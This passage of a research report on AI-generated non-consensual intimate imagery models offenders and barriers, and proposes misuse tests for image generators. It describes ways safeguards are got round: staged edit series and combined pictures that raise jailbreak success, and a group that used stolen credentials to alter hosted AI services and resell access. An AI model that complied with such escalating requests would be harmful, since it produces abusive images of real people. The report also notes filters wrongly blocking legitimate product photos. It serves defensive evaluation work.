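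In October 2025, one nudify app added a clause to its terms that allowed it to end its reward scheme and remove credits from users' accounts. It had been the most frequently mentioned app in the six Reddit forums that Medeiros and colleagues studied, but mentions then dropped sharply, and most of the later ones were complaints from people who had lost their credits. The researchers see this as evidence that a provider's actions can disrupt promotion.

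That is plausible, since people who posted links to earn credits had no reason to continue once the credits were worthless. But the figures measure only advertising, so former promoters may have kept using the app, and some moved to its competitors. When a Reddit user asked that month why he could no longer reach a particular app, one reply was a referral link to another. The fall in mentions also covers a single app over a few weeks, and nothing shows whether the total number of referral links fell.

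### What warnings do

Controlled experiments avoid most of these problems because who meets the barrier is random. Jeremy Prichard, Richard Wortley and colleagues ran two in Australia using "honeypots", fake websites that record what visitors try to do. In the first, published in 2022, more than 400 young men clicked on an advertisement for a site offering a legal genre of pornography with young-looking adults, which the researchers used as a stand-in for illegal material. Some men went straight to the entrance page, and others first saw one of four warnings, about harm to viewers, harm to the people shown, police being able to trace visitors, or possible illegality. Men who saw a warning were less likely to try to enter, and the messages about police and the law appeared to work best.

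The second experiment resembled NCII more closely. Its website offered free pornography to men who uploaded sexual images of women, and the warning said that sharing such images without consent may be a crime. Again, men who saw the warning were less likely to continue. Because the men were randomly allocated, the warnings very likely caused these differences. However, the researchers measured only one decision on one site, so they could not tell whether men who turned back uploaded the images elsewhere.

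Pornhub's British site tested a warning on a much larger scale. From March 2022, anyone who searched for terms associated with child sexual abuse material saw a message that such material is illegal, and a chatbot called reThink pointed them to confidential help. A 2024 evaluation by Joel Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues found that these searches fell over the 18 months studied, and that about four fifths of the sessions with a warning had only one. Millions of warnings led to 1,656 requests for information about the helpline and about 68 calls or chats. The evaluation had no randomized control group, and users could have taken their searches to other sites.

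In an earlier study, Chad Steel found that searches for child sexual abuse material fell by 67% within a year of Google and Microsoft blocking them in 2013. He found no similar fall on the Russian search engine Yandex, which had taken no such steps, so a general loss of interest is an unlikely explanation.

These results only partly apply to synthetic NCII. People who look for child sexual abuse material generally know that it is illegal and that most others find it abhorrent, so a warning mainly reminds them that someone may be watching. Offenders who do not know they are breaking the law, like many of those Mortreux and colleagues interviewed, would learn something new from a warning, so it could affect them more. But someone who wants a picture of one particular woman has a more specific aim than someone browsing for pornography, and may be harder to distract.

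Nudify operators also have no reason to discourage their own customers, so search engines, app stores and mainstream image generators would have to display the warnings. Medeiros and colleagues cite *Think Twice Before You Search*, a 2025 report on how to design such messages for people who search for NCII. A good trial with nudify users would randomise whether they see a warning when they search or upload, and record whether the same people tried again with other words or other tools. The Australian experiments did not record this, and without it researchers cannot tell whether people stopped or switched.

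### What the law does alone

Umbach and colleagues found in their 2023 survey that people in countries with laws specifically on deepfake pornography still reported offending, and suggest that these laws are an inadequate deterrent. South Korea, four US states and parts of Australia had such laws, while Belgium, Denmark, France, Mexico, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain had none. Yet Belgium had the lowest rate of reported offending and the United States had the highest.

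A single survey cannot show how much offending there would have been without the law, so we cannot infer from this that laws fail, let alone that they encourage offending. Offending can continue even where a law reduces it. Legislators may also act first where the problem is worst. And because the survey covered respondents' whole adult lives, some of the acts they reported came before the law.

Discussions on 4chan are more informative because they show how users weigh the risk. When one user asked in October 2025 whether the new American law had led to any arrests, another replied that it had not and that people were posting celebrity deepfakes every day. A British user told others that celebrity fakes were still legal in the United Kingdom. These users may be wrong about the law, but a law can deter people only through what they believe about it. Criminologists have long found that the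 perceived chance of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment, and these users put that chance near zero.

The law did change some people's behaviour, but they hid their activity and carried on. Long-standing members wrote that they shared their more extreme images in encrypted private groups because they thought the American law did not cover such groups. Another member described a well-known maker of adapters who distributed them only through peer-to-peer downloads "because he is American". These people are unusually well informed, and a student who has never visited a forum might react quite differently to learning that something he did as a joke is a crime.

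Most of this evidence dates from before May 2026, when American platforms were first required to remove reported images. The European Union's ban on nudification tools took effect only in early December 2026. Because it targets the tools, it could make access harder even for people who have never heard of the ban. Vergnolle doubts that adding new provisions is better than vigorously enforcing existing rules.

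### Who stops and who moves

Offenders differ in how much a barrier costs them, which depends on their skill and on how much they want the image.

| People | Likely response | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Casual users of a mainstream product | Many stop when it refuses | Moderate: public output on X fell steeply, but nobody tracked private use |
| People about to visit a site or share an image | Some turn back after a warning | Strong for one decision on one site, weak for nudify tools |
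| Promoters who want credits | Stop advertising an app that no longer pays, and some switch to another | Weak: one app over a few weeks |
| Regular forum members | Switch sites or move to private groups | Fairly strong that many do, weak on how many stop |
| People who run models on their own computers | Carry on, with some delay if adapters disappear | Strong, because no provider can refuse them |
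| Former partners who want to cause harm | Unknown | None of these studies identified them |

Evidence that offenders stop is the hardest to obtain because people who stop rarely leave a record of it. Forum researchers can quote a man who has moved to a private group, but a student who gave up after one refusal has no reason to write about it. Studies of forums therefore tend to exaggerate displacement. Counts from a single platform, such as X, have the opposite bias because people who move elsewhere look the same as people who stop.

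For former partners, even the direction of the effect of harder access is uncertain. A vengeful man may try several tools, or he may depend completely on an easy one. If he can't make the image, he can still threaten the woman, share real pictures of her or pass off a picture of someone else as her. Counting only synthetic images would miss this abuse and make the restriction look successful.

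## A threat model built from the evidence

Security researchers often rank attackers by skill. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), for example, sorts people who use AI in cyberattacks into five tiers, from low-skill attackers who strike in large numbers to operators with state-level resources. Ranking by skill works poorly for NCII because a former partner with no technical skill may do more damage than an expert who makes pictures of an actress for a forum. The six profiles below therefore combine skill with motive and closeness to the target.

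### Six profiles

| Profile | Skill | Closeness to target | Tool | Persistence | Sharing | Likely response to a barrier | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious experimenter | Low | Varies, often an acquaintance | Chatbot or free nudify tool | Minutes | Optional | Usually stops | Moderate on motive, weak on stopping |
| Person seeking peers' approval | Low to moderate | Someone the group knows | Nudify tool or editing app | Lasts while friends respond well | Essential, mostly in private chats | Stops if it looks risky, or asks a friend to make the image | Moderate |
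| Aggrieved partner or former partner | Usually low | Very close | Whatever is to hand, including real images | High while the anger lasts | To family, colleagues or the target | Tries another tool or another form of abuse | Strong that they exist, very weak on response |
| Extorter | Low for each image, sometimes well organised | Usually a stranger | Anything that works from one photo | High while it pays | Threatens first | Switches tools | Moderate from victims, almost none from offenders |
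| Forum hobbyist | Moderate to high | Celebrities on some boards, ordinary people on others | Open-weight model with adapters | High | On forums and in private groups | Moves or carries on | Strong on public conduct, weak on numbers |
| Commercial operator | High, or hired | None | Runs a nudify tool | High while it is profitable | Delivers to customers | Changes name, supplier or advertising | Strong on the business, weak on the people |

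These profiles combine findings from several sources, and no study has sorted offenders into these groups. Most of the evidence on experimenters, approval-seekers and partners comes from the interviews by Flynn and colleagues (2025) and Mortreux and colleagues (2019), and from the three-country survey that Hedrih (2026) describes. Medeiros and colleagues (2026) and Cui and colleagues (2026) observed the hobbyists, while Gibson and colleagues (2024) and ISD (2026) examined the commercial tools. The column on barriers is the most speculative because hardly anyone has tracked what offenders do after a refusal.

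One person may fit several profiles. The man in the Australian interviews who shared altered pictures of his former partner in workplace chat groups wanted revenge, but he also called the pictures "art" and described the attention they brought him. He made videos with tools that a friend subscribed to. A developer who saw only the friend's account could not tell that the victim's former partner was behind the request.

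The table has no separate row for someone who makes images for his own sexual use, although Le and Döring (2026) found such men on Reddit. He may start out like the experimenter and, if it becomes a habit, become as persistent as the hobbyist without ever posting anything. Döring and Le suggest dividing offenders more simply, by whether they target people they know or public figures and whether they act alone or in a community. That would be easier to apply to forum posts, but it would group the experimenter with the vengeful former partner.

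### Expected harm

To compare the profiles, a developer can estimate the harm that each is likely to cause in a year and add up the results:

expected harm = Σ (N × a × s × v)

Σ means "add up over all profiles". N is the number of people who fit a profile, a is the chance that one of them makes an attempt during the year, s is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and v is the severity, or the total harm a successful offender does that year.

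*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same four factors for nine kinds of cyberattack, except that it counts attempts per attacker. The experts consulted for the paper disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, and that caution applies even more to estimates for NCII. Surveys give a rough idea of N for casual offenders, but v is largely guesswork for every profile.

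A barrier reduces the total, but some of the people it stops will succeed elsewhere:

harm prevented = Σ (N × a × s × b × (v − d × w))

Here b is the share of otherwise successful offenders that the barrier stops, d is the share of those who then succeed by another route, and w is the severity of what they do by that route. If an offender moves from a public chatbot to a private app and keeps the picture to himself, w is smaller than v. If a former partner who can't make a fake posts a real picture instead, w may be larger than v, and the barrier could do harm.

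Diffusion of benefits can also bring the displacement term close to zero or make it negative. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes an evaluation of a British community programme in which benefits spread to 23% of the 383 surrounding zones examined, while crime moved into only 2%. This pattern may not hold for websites.

### How patience determines displacement

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate how many people a barrier stops. A red team measures how long it takes to get past the safeguards, and the developer compares this with a "willingness to pay" distribution, an estimate of how much time different people would spend trying. Anyone who would spend less time than the safeguards take to get past is counted as giving up.

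The paper's example concerns large-scale harm, and an attempt counts only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it. Such a model would leave out a student who wants a fake nude of his classmate. The method still works for him if the developer measures how long he will keep trying in minutes instead of weeks.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that casual users are willing to spend 15 minutes on average, and that the share still trying after t minutes is e^(−t/15), where e is about 2.718. If finding another tool and overcoming doubts about it takes a refused user the equivalent of 18 minutes, 30% will switch. If he has already seen a nudify app advertised and switching takes two minutes, 88% will. If former partners are willing to spend ten hours on average, 97% will switch even when it takes 18 minutes.

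How much a refusal helps therefore depends partly on things the developer doesn't control, because even a perfect filter on one product can't make an image harder to get than it is from the easiest alternative.

### An example with invented numbers

The next table compares two barriers that a developer of a hosted generator might add. One is a reliable refusal of plain requests, which mainly affects casual users. The other is a stronger filter that stops a few experts who would get past a weaker one. All the inputs are invented. For simplicity, each barrier affects only one group, and displaced offenders do as much harm as before.

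| | Casual users and the refusal | Experts and the stronger filter |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100,000 | 500 |
| Chance of an attempt | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of success without the barrier | 80% | 80% |
| Successful offenders | 8,000 | 200 |
| Severity per offender | 1 | 20 |
| Expected harm | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Share the barrier stops | 70% | 25% |
| Share of those who succeed elsewhere | 30% | 60% |
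| Offenders prevented | 3,920 | 20 |
| Harm prevented | 3,920 | 400 |

The refusal prevents almost ten times as much harm as the filter, even though each expert does 20 times as much harm as a casual user. The filter would prevent more harm only if each expert did more than 196 times as much harm as a casual user (3,920 ÷ 20).

That threshold is high but reachable. The busiest account that Cui and colleagues found posted 780 items in 41 days, so it passed 196 in under 11 days. If each item did as much harm as one casual user's picture, stopping 20 people like that would prevent more harm than stopping thousands of students. But most makers produce far less, and many run models on their own computers, where a hosted product's filter can't affect them.

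The result also depends on displacement. If 88% of refused casual users succeed elsewhere, refusing them prevents only 672 units of harm, and the threshold falls to 34. Before deciding that casual users matter most, a developer needs to know how many of them would go to a nudify site instead.

### One operator with thousands of users

So far, the experts have made images only for themselves or a forum. Now suppose that some of the 50 experts whom the filter stops each sell access to 5,000 customers, all of them outside the original 100,000, and that each customer does one unit of harm a year. A stopped operator has a 40% chance of failing to find another model to sell. If he does fail, 20% of his customers give up and the others find another supplier. The average harm prevented for each operator is then:

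5,000 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 400

One such operator counts as much as all 50 experts in the original example. If nine of the 50 are operators, the filter prevents 4,000 units, more than the refusal does. If an operator has 50,000 customers, one is enough for the filter to prevent more than the refusal. Some nudify sites may well be that large, judging by the traffic ISD measured, although most visitors pay nothing.

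The two barriers also support each other. When fewer operators are in business, casual users who are refused have fewer places to go. If this reduced displacement among casual users from 30% to 20%, refusals would prevent 4,480 units instead of 3,920.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a real case with this structure, involving a group the company calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft, its members used stolen customer credentials to get into hosted AI services, altered what the services would do, and resold access with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities and other prohibited content. Some members created the tools, others supplied them at various prices, and the customers made the images.

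Microsoft sued in December 2024 and obtained a court order to seize a website the group depended on. Someone emailed Microsoft's lawyers claiming that one of the services had more than 3,500 users, but Microsoft did not confirm this. Microsoft reported that the seizure disrupted the group and set members against one another, but not how many customers found another supplier, which is the number needed to estimate the displacement term.

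### The problem of severity

A model that counts offenders can give almost no weight to the most harmful ones. The example assigns every casual user a severity of 1, but some people who use simple tools do much more harm than others. Suppose that 2% of the 8,000 are former partners who send the picture to the victim's family and employer, and that each of these 160 does 50 units of harm. Together they do 8,000 units, slightly more than the other 7,840 combined. If the refusal stops none of them, it prevents 24% of the harm from casual tools instead of 49%.

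Severity is therefore a good reason to plan for more than the most common offender, though a weak one for building the threat model around a skilled attacker again, since former partners can do severe harm with no skill. Even if former partners are few, a developer can give them their own profile and report the harm they do separately instead of averaging it with the harm done by other offenders.

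The weights are much harder to choose. Criminal cases seem a poor measure of severity, because none of the ten offenders whom Flynn and colleagues interviewed reported any legal penalty. Three of the victims had tried to report the abuse to the police, who took no action. Counting only the person whose face appears also leaves out some of the harm. Döring and Le point out that performers whose pornography is used to make a deepfake have not consented either, and that researchers have mostly ignored them.

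### Offenders whom surveys miss

Henry's ten-country survey showed that online panels reach some people who make threats. But victims most often named a current or former partner as the offender, so many of the people these panels reach probably belong with the aggrieved partners, and the panels may include almost no strangers who extort money for a living.

A panel would miss such people even if they were willing to answer. Suppose that 1,000 professional extorters lived among the 341 million adults of the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. A perfectly random sample of 7,231 people would contain, on average:

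1,000 × 7,231 ÷ 341,000,000 = 0.02 extorters

If each extorter threatened 200 different adults a year in those countries, the same sample would contain about four of their victims. Surveys of victims are therefore a better way to find this profile, but they still need to be very large.

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American clearinghouse, received more than 50,000 reports of financial sextortion of minors in 2025, up from more than 36,000 in 2024 (NCMEC, 2026). Most came from online services. These figures count reports rather than offenders and include cases with real images, so they can't be used as N for synthetic NCII.

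AI may also make extortion easier to attempt. *Traces of Abuse* (2026) explains that an extorter once had to persuade the victim to send an intimate picture, but can now make one from a public photograph and begin with the threat. He still has to contact the victim and collect the money, so an image generator's refusal is only one of several ways to stop him. Extorters also still use the old approach, since the extortion victims in the Australian interviews had all met someone online first.

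Researchers can reach people who admit to serious offences. *Findings from a Survey of CSAM Perpetrators on Digital Platform Use* (Soloveva) reports on 20,592 adults who said they had searched for or viewed child sexual abuse material. A similar survey of extorters would help, though people who offend for money may have less reason to take part. Until one exists, a low number of extorters in a panel is no evidence that they are rare.

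### Casual users who learn

A refused user might learn to run a model himself, and the barrier would then have turned a casual offender into a skilled one. In the example, the refusal stops 5,600 casual users and prevents 3,920 units of harm. If 196 of those users (3.5%) became experts because of the refusal, and each did 20 units of harm a year, they would cancel out the entire benefit.

Nobody knows whether the true figure is above or below 3.5%. Medeiros and colleagues' data on educators can't settle the question because they have no comparison group. They also cover only people who had already joined a forum, which most casual users probably never do. A student whose request is refused has little reason to spend an evening on software when a nudify tool will make the image.

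Easy success can also draw people in. A curious user who gets a picture at once may show it to friends, and their praise gives him a reason to make more. A fair estimate would take the number of people a refusal pushes into learning and subtract the number it keeps from starting a habit.

Tools are likely to change faster than users do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that accessible AI tools have substantially lowered the barrier to making harmful synthetic content at scale. Someone whose skills haven't improved in the past year may therefore be able to do what only a hobbyist could do a year ago. Beginners may not benefit most in every field, since Murray and colleagues found that AI did not consistently help low-level cyberattackers more than high-level ones, or the reverse. For NCII, a developer can account for gains among both less skilled and more skilled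 users by revising each profile's chance of success whenever a new tool becomes popular.

### What remains of the skilled attacker

*Generative AI Misuse* (2024) found that most reported cases, across many kinds of misuse, relied on easily accessible functions and needed little expertise, so a threat model should not assume that misuse usually requires a technical attack. Developers also cannot assume that the attacker is an outsider. In *Technology facilitated abuse and the security paradox*, Hutchings criticises the same assumption in defences against abusive partners.

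The evidence supports other parts of the model. Hobbyists and operators look for weaknesses and adapt when someone fixes one, and a test by skilled people still gives a useful upper limit.

The most important surviving assumption is that one person's success can spread, so an operator's skill matters even if his customers have none. When it does spread, some of the usual deterrents stop working. An experimenter may hesitate to act under his own name, but Storm-2139 used other people's credentials. A ban or police report based on the account alone would have targeted an AI service customer whose credentials had leaked.

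## What should change in misuse evaluations

A misuse evaluation tests how readily a model produces prohibited output. Most published evaluations of image models focus on attempts to trick the model, or combine sexual images with violence, hate and fraud in one result. Readers can learn little from them about whether a model would comply if a student uploaded a classmate's profile photo and plainly asked for a nude.

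### How developers test now

Developers disclose very different amounts about their safety testing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* gives failure rates for two new models in each category of prohibited content. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes tests for NCII and child abuse material but gives only relative results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) gives quality scores for ten kinds of photo editing but no safety results. Its *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), from four months earlier, also gives quality scores without safety results. xAI does not appear to have published any test results for its image model.

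Academic researchers have published more detail. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested each of four systems with 5,940 plain editing requests. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared text prompts with photo edits, combinations of pictures and series of edits.

| Tester | Inputs | Whom the tester imitates | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Prompts designed to break the rules | Someone determined to get a prohibited image | Unsafe image shown for 0.52% and 1.04% of sexual prompts |
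| Google DeepMind | Not specified | Specialists looking for weaknesses | None |
| Black Forest Labs | About 3,800 text prompts and photo edits | People who ask directly and people who disguise the request | Failure rates relative to the worst model |
| Yang and colleagues | Photo edits | An ordinary user with a plain request | Share of requests refused |
| Lee and colleagues | Text prompts, photo edits, combined pictures, series of edits | Someone whose separate inputs all look harmless | Share of attempts that produced harmful content |

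OpenAI tested its whole safety system, which checks the request, any uploaded picture and the finished image. The percentages for sexual prompts match one and two failures in about 193 prompts. OpenAI puts compromising depictions of real people in a miscellaneous category, along with religious satire and attempts to defeat the safeguards, so the percentages for sexual prompts are not rates for NCII. In the miscellaneous category, 1.64% and 1.53% of prompts led to an unsafe image. OpenAI warns that its prompts do not represent ordinary traffic, and it does not report what happens when a refused user tries again.

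Black Forest Labs came closer to testing for the typical offence. It hired an outside firm, Cinder, whose tests included direct requests and edits that undress a clothed person. Human reviewers judged whether the person in the result was undressed and still identifiable. The company reports that its models had over ten times fewer vulnerabilities than other popular open-weight models. Anyone deciding whether to use a model also needs its actual failure rate, which could be as high as 6% if the other models failed on 60% of prompts, but no more than 0.5% if they failed on 5%.

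Yang and colleagues come closest to imitating an ordinary user. They paired 660 images with nine general instructions, three of them harmful in intent, and used each system's default settings. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image blocked 87.1% of the harmful requests, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini blocked 81.6%. On 200 everyday photos unrelated to any risk category, Gemini blocked 88.8% of the harmful requests, but OpenAI's model blocked only 68.5%. Both companies now offer newer models.

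The 68.5% figure measures decisions to allow or refuse requests, and the researchers did not check whether the resulting images were harmful. In the main set, OpenAI's model refused every request to add unsafe elements to a picture but allowed a third of the requests to make unsafe content more prominent. An everyday photo has no unsafe content to make more prominent, so many of the allowed requests may have produced harmless pictures. The benchmark also covers 11 kinds of risk, and none of its instructions was written for NCII.

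### A test matched to ordinary offenders

In a test matched to ordinary offenders, the tester uploads a photo of a clothed adult who is not a public figure and asks in everyday words for a sexual image. If the product refuses, the tester tries again, up to a limit of perhaps five attempts or 15 minutes. Some sessions begin with a harmless edit and move towards a sexual one in stages. Testers don't use special software or methods from forums.

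The photos should show private people because a product may recognise a celebrity and refuse for that reason alone. They should include men as well as women, since many men report being targets, and should cover a range of ages, skin colours and everyday clothes.

The testers should be ordinary people too. A security specialist asked to write a plain request may produce one that no student would type. The developer could instead give people without technical experience a goal and let them choose their own words. It also needs a fixed, unpublished set of requests to compare one version of the product with the next. Both sets of requests need to be very varied, since Yang and colleagues found that OpenAI's model treated two harmful instructions very differently even though an automated moderation tool had given them the same risk score. They suspect that particular words triggered the refusals.

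Evaluations should include separate sessions for gradual escalation, because a filter may check each request on its own and miss where the series is heading. Lee and colleagues tested this by trying to generate the same 781 harmful images in different ways.

| Route to the same harmful image | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One text prompt | 26.4% | 44.0% |
| Edit of one picture | 29.0% | 51.6% |
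| Combination of several pictures | 34.8% | 43.5% |
| Series of edits | 31.3% | 53.9% |

With both models, a series of edits succeeded more often than a single text prompt, by five points for GPT-5 and ten for Gemini. With a single edit, only GPT-5's increase is small enough to be chance. These rates cover every kind of harm in the benchmark. They also do not show how either product handles a photo of a real person, because the series began with a picture the model had generated.

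### What counts as a failure

A sexualised picture of a partly clothed person should count as a failure even if it shows no nudity. Many Grok users asked for such pictures, and someone who wants to embarrass a classmate may need nothing more explicit. xAI itself eventually said it would stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis", according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

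How an evaluation defines failure can greatly change the failure rate it reports. In *Safety Evaluation of Google’s Gemini Nano Banana Image Model* (2025), 24 attempts produced 21 images, and reviewers judged 12 suggestive and 7 explicit. The failure rate among those images is 90% if suggestive images count as failures and 33% if they don't. The sample is too small to show much about the product, but the gap between the two rates is a good reason to report suggestive and explicit images separately.

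A strict definition can lead developers to block legitimate requests. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, someone in the lingerie and sleepwear trade complains that the filters have blocked ordinary product pictures for weeks. A developer could pass the strictest test by refusing to edit any picture of a person, so the same test should include legitimate requests. Yang and colleagues included them and found that, on everyday photos, Gemini blocked 3.6% of harmless edits and OpenAI's model blocked 0.7%. With so few wrongful refusals, OpenAI probably had room to be stricter.

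### Which version of the product

Many researchers test a model through its API because they can send thousands of requests automatically, but the student uses an app. Yang and colleagues tested one open-weight model, Qwen Image Edit, on their own computers and through the API of its developer, Alibaba. On their own computers, the model allowed every request. Through the API, 61.9% of requests involving unsafe sexual images were blocked. The model was essentially the same in both tests, and the difference came from the system Alibaba had built around it.

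The developer should therefore test every route customers can use to reach the model, with a new account and the default settings, on both free and paid plans. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) did much of this for Grok by testing the mobile app, the website and the account on X. Grok's users discovered that a restriction on one of these may not apply to the others. The developer should publish the rate for the weakest route, since an average would hide it.

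### Effort to first success

The average success rate is the share of all attempts that produce a prohibited image. It doesn't measure how long an offender has to keep trying, which offenders care about. Two products can have the same average even if very different numbers of people get the images they want.

Suppose each user has one photo. With product A, every attempt has a 20% chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts. With product B, every attempt succeeds for one photo in five, and no attempt succeeds for the others.

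| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate per attempt | 20% | 20% |
| Users who succeed if everyone tries once | 20% | 20% |
| Users who succeed if everyone tries up to five times | 67% | 20% |
| Users who succeed if half give up after each refusal | 33% | 20% |

The 67% is 1 − 0.8⁵, the chance of at least one success in five attempts. The 33% comes from a general formula, in which p is the chance of success per attempt and r is the share of refused users who try again:

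users who succeed = p ÷ (1 − r × (1 − p)) = 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.33

A developer who published only the average would make A and B look equally safe. Developers should publish the share of sessions that have succeeded after one attempt, two attempts and so on up to the limit, along with the minutes taken. They should also include sessions that reach the limit without success. If they reported only the average effort of successful sessions, a product that let 1% of users make a prohibited image immediately would look worse than one that let everyone make one after ten minutes.

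Product B is also less safe than it looks if the offender has more than one photo. A former boyfriend with 50 pictures of a woman can try one after another until one works, so some sessions should give the tester several photos of the same person.

### What a clean result means

Suppose that the developer improves the product and the next 1,000 tests produce no failures. The true failure rate could be zero, but it could also be low enough that 1,000 tests happened to miss it. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

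(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) = 0.003, or 0.3%

The answer is close to 3 ÷ n, so statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. The last column below applies the limit to a service that receives a million such requests a day.

| Tests with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Prohibited images a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | Up to 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | Up to 300 |
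| 100,000 | 0.003% | Up to 30 |

The million requests must be like those in the test, because the failure rate doesn't apply to harmless requests. A million such requests is a high figure for most products, but not implausible for the largest. xAI said its video tool had made 1.245 billion videos in 30 days, or about 41 million a day (Social Media Today, 2026). The New York Times (2026) estimated that Grok's public account posted at least 200,000 sexualised images of women a day at the height of the Grok craze. At a failure rate of 0.3%, a service that receives 10,000 requests a day like those in the test would produce at most 30 prohibited images a day.

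The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's figures. If one sexual prompt in 193 got through, the measured rate is 0.52%, but a true rate of up to 2.4% would still be plausible. Because of this uncertainty, the apparent improvement from the previous model's 2.07%, which would amount to three fewer failures, is not statistically significant.

Developers can also fool themselves about how many tests they have run. If 1,000 tests consist of ten requests for each of 100 photos, the results for one photo will tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than 1,000 separate photos would. With m requests per photo and a correlation of ρ between their results, the usual correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. If ρ is 0.2, the correction is:

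1,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 357 effective tests

The highest plausible rate then rises from 0.3% to about 0.8%. After a clean result, the developer cannot estimate ρ from the test itself, because there are no failures to compare. Using many photos with few requests for each is safer.

A test of 100,000 attempts is feasible only if software sends the requests and judges most of the images. Automated judges can be fairly accurate. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between the average ratings of three AI models and those of three people. But a judge that misses one harmful image in 20 would miss some of the rare failures, so people should check a random sample of the images it passes. Recruited testers can run far fewer sessions, but their requests will show whether the automated ones resemble what people actually type.

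### Consent and synthetic faces

Testers cannot use a stranger's photo, because a successful attempt would create an image the safeguard is supposed to prevent. They can instead use photos of adults who have agreed to the test, or synthetic faces that don't depict a real person.

Synthetic faces are cheap and plentiful, and the Tech Transparency Project used them to test nudify apps. They can stand in for real photos only if products treat both the same way, and Yang and colleagues found some evidence that products do. For Gemini, OpenAI's model and the local version of Qwen, the share of requests allowed differed by less than two percentage points between AI-generated and human-made images. Alibaba's API was slightly stricter with AI-generated ones. Because the comparison covered all kinds of images, developers should still check whether the result holds for portraits. A practical design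 would use synthetic faces for most sessions and a smaller group of consenting adults to confirm that the results match.

Before they agree, those adults need to know who will see the images, when the tester will delete them, and that an outside tester cannot delete copies from the provider's servers. Consent to one test does not cover appearing in a published benchmark.

Even researchers doing defensive work sometimes cannot produce the material they need. For *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), researchers planned to edit safe images into harmful ones and harmful images into safe ones to test whether filters could tell them apart. The editing tool, Google's Nano Banana, refused to generate explicit harmful content, so they could carry out only part of the plan.

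### Testing and the law

No version of this test can use images of children. Creating child sexual abuse material is a crime in the United Kingdom even if the image is AI-generated, and the law made no general exception for testers. A minister told the House of Lords in November 2025 that testers "could be liable to prosecution if they create illegal images during testing" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). A Home Office letter from the same month explains that developers therefore cannot identify when their safeguards fail or verify that a fix works (Hanson, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, 2025).

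The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April 2026, offers a way round this. It allows the Secretary of State to make regulations giving authorised testers a defence to specified offences. According to Hanson, the defence can cover child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography and NCII, and it extends to the whole United Kingdom.

The government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes the defence as a delegated power, so the Act protects no tester until ministers make regulations and authorise particular testers. Only certain provisions of the Act came into force on 29 June 2026, according to the law firm DWF's guide *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The government does not appear to have made any testing regulations by early December, so developers should not assume that the defence is available.

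Tests on adults do not have to wait for it. An image made with the subject's informed consent is not NCII, and a synthetic face does not belong to a real person. Testers who build their own tools need more caution, because *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 99* (2026) creates an offence of making or supplying "purported intimate image generators". A researcher who tunes a model to undress people is in a different position from a company that tests its own general-purpose product, even if both want to prevent abuse.

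### Why expert red teams still matter

Testers who make plain requests will not find the weaknesses that forum hobbyists and commercial operators look for. Developers still need specialists to find them, because one skilled person can pass a method on to thousands of unskilled ones. British law enforcement has seen this among people who sexually abuse children. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet describes offenders who share techniques on forums and sell specially trained models at a considerable profit.

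Developers could make expert tests more useful by measuring whether a method spreads easily. After a red team succeeds, it could give its method to a tester with no technical experience, under the same controls as the rest of the test. If the novice succeeds in five minutes, anyone who reads about the method could do the same, but if the novice fails, the method is mainly dangerous when experts use it. The red team should also record whether one fix stops the method or whether a small change makes it work again.

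How much an expert's discovery matters, compared with the results of the offender-matched test, depends mostly on how many people could use it. Suppose 100,000 casual users each make one attempt a year, and the offender-matched test finds that 5% succeed, producing 5,000 images. An expert then finds a method that works 80% of the time. If ten people use it once each, it adds eight images. It would add 5,000, as many as the casual users make, if 6,250 people used it once each (5,000 ÷ 0.8). An operator who built the method into a nudify tool could reach that many people quickly.

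The developer should keep the two results separate, and a bad result on either should be enough to delay a release. With a single combined score, a product that resists experts could pass even though it gives the student the picture he wants on his second attempt.

Estimating a low failure rate takes thousands of sessions with plain requests, though software can run most of them. A red team needs to find a weakness only once to prove it exists, so its time is better spent on new methods than on repeating old ones. For a hosted product, most sessions should use plain requests, but red teaming may still take most of the staff's time.

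### Monitoring after release

Any test before release depends on guesses about what people will ask for and how long they will persist. After release, the operator of a hosted tool can see from its records what people ask for and whether a refused user stops, repeats the request, rewords it or uploads another photo. The share of refused users who try again is the r in the formula for effort to first success, and nobody has published it for a mainstream image product.

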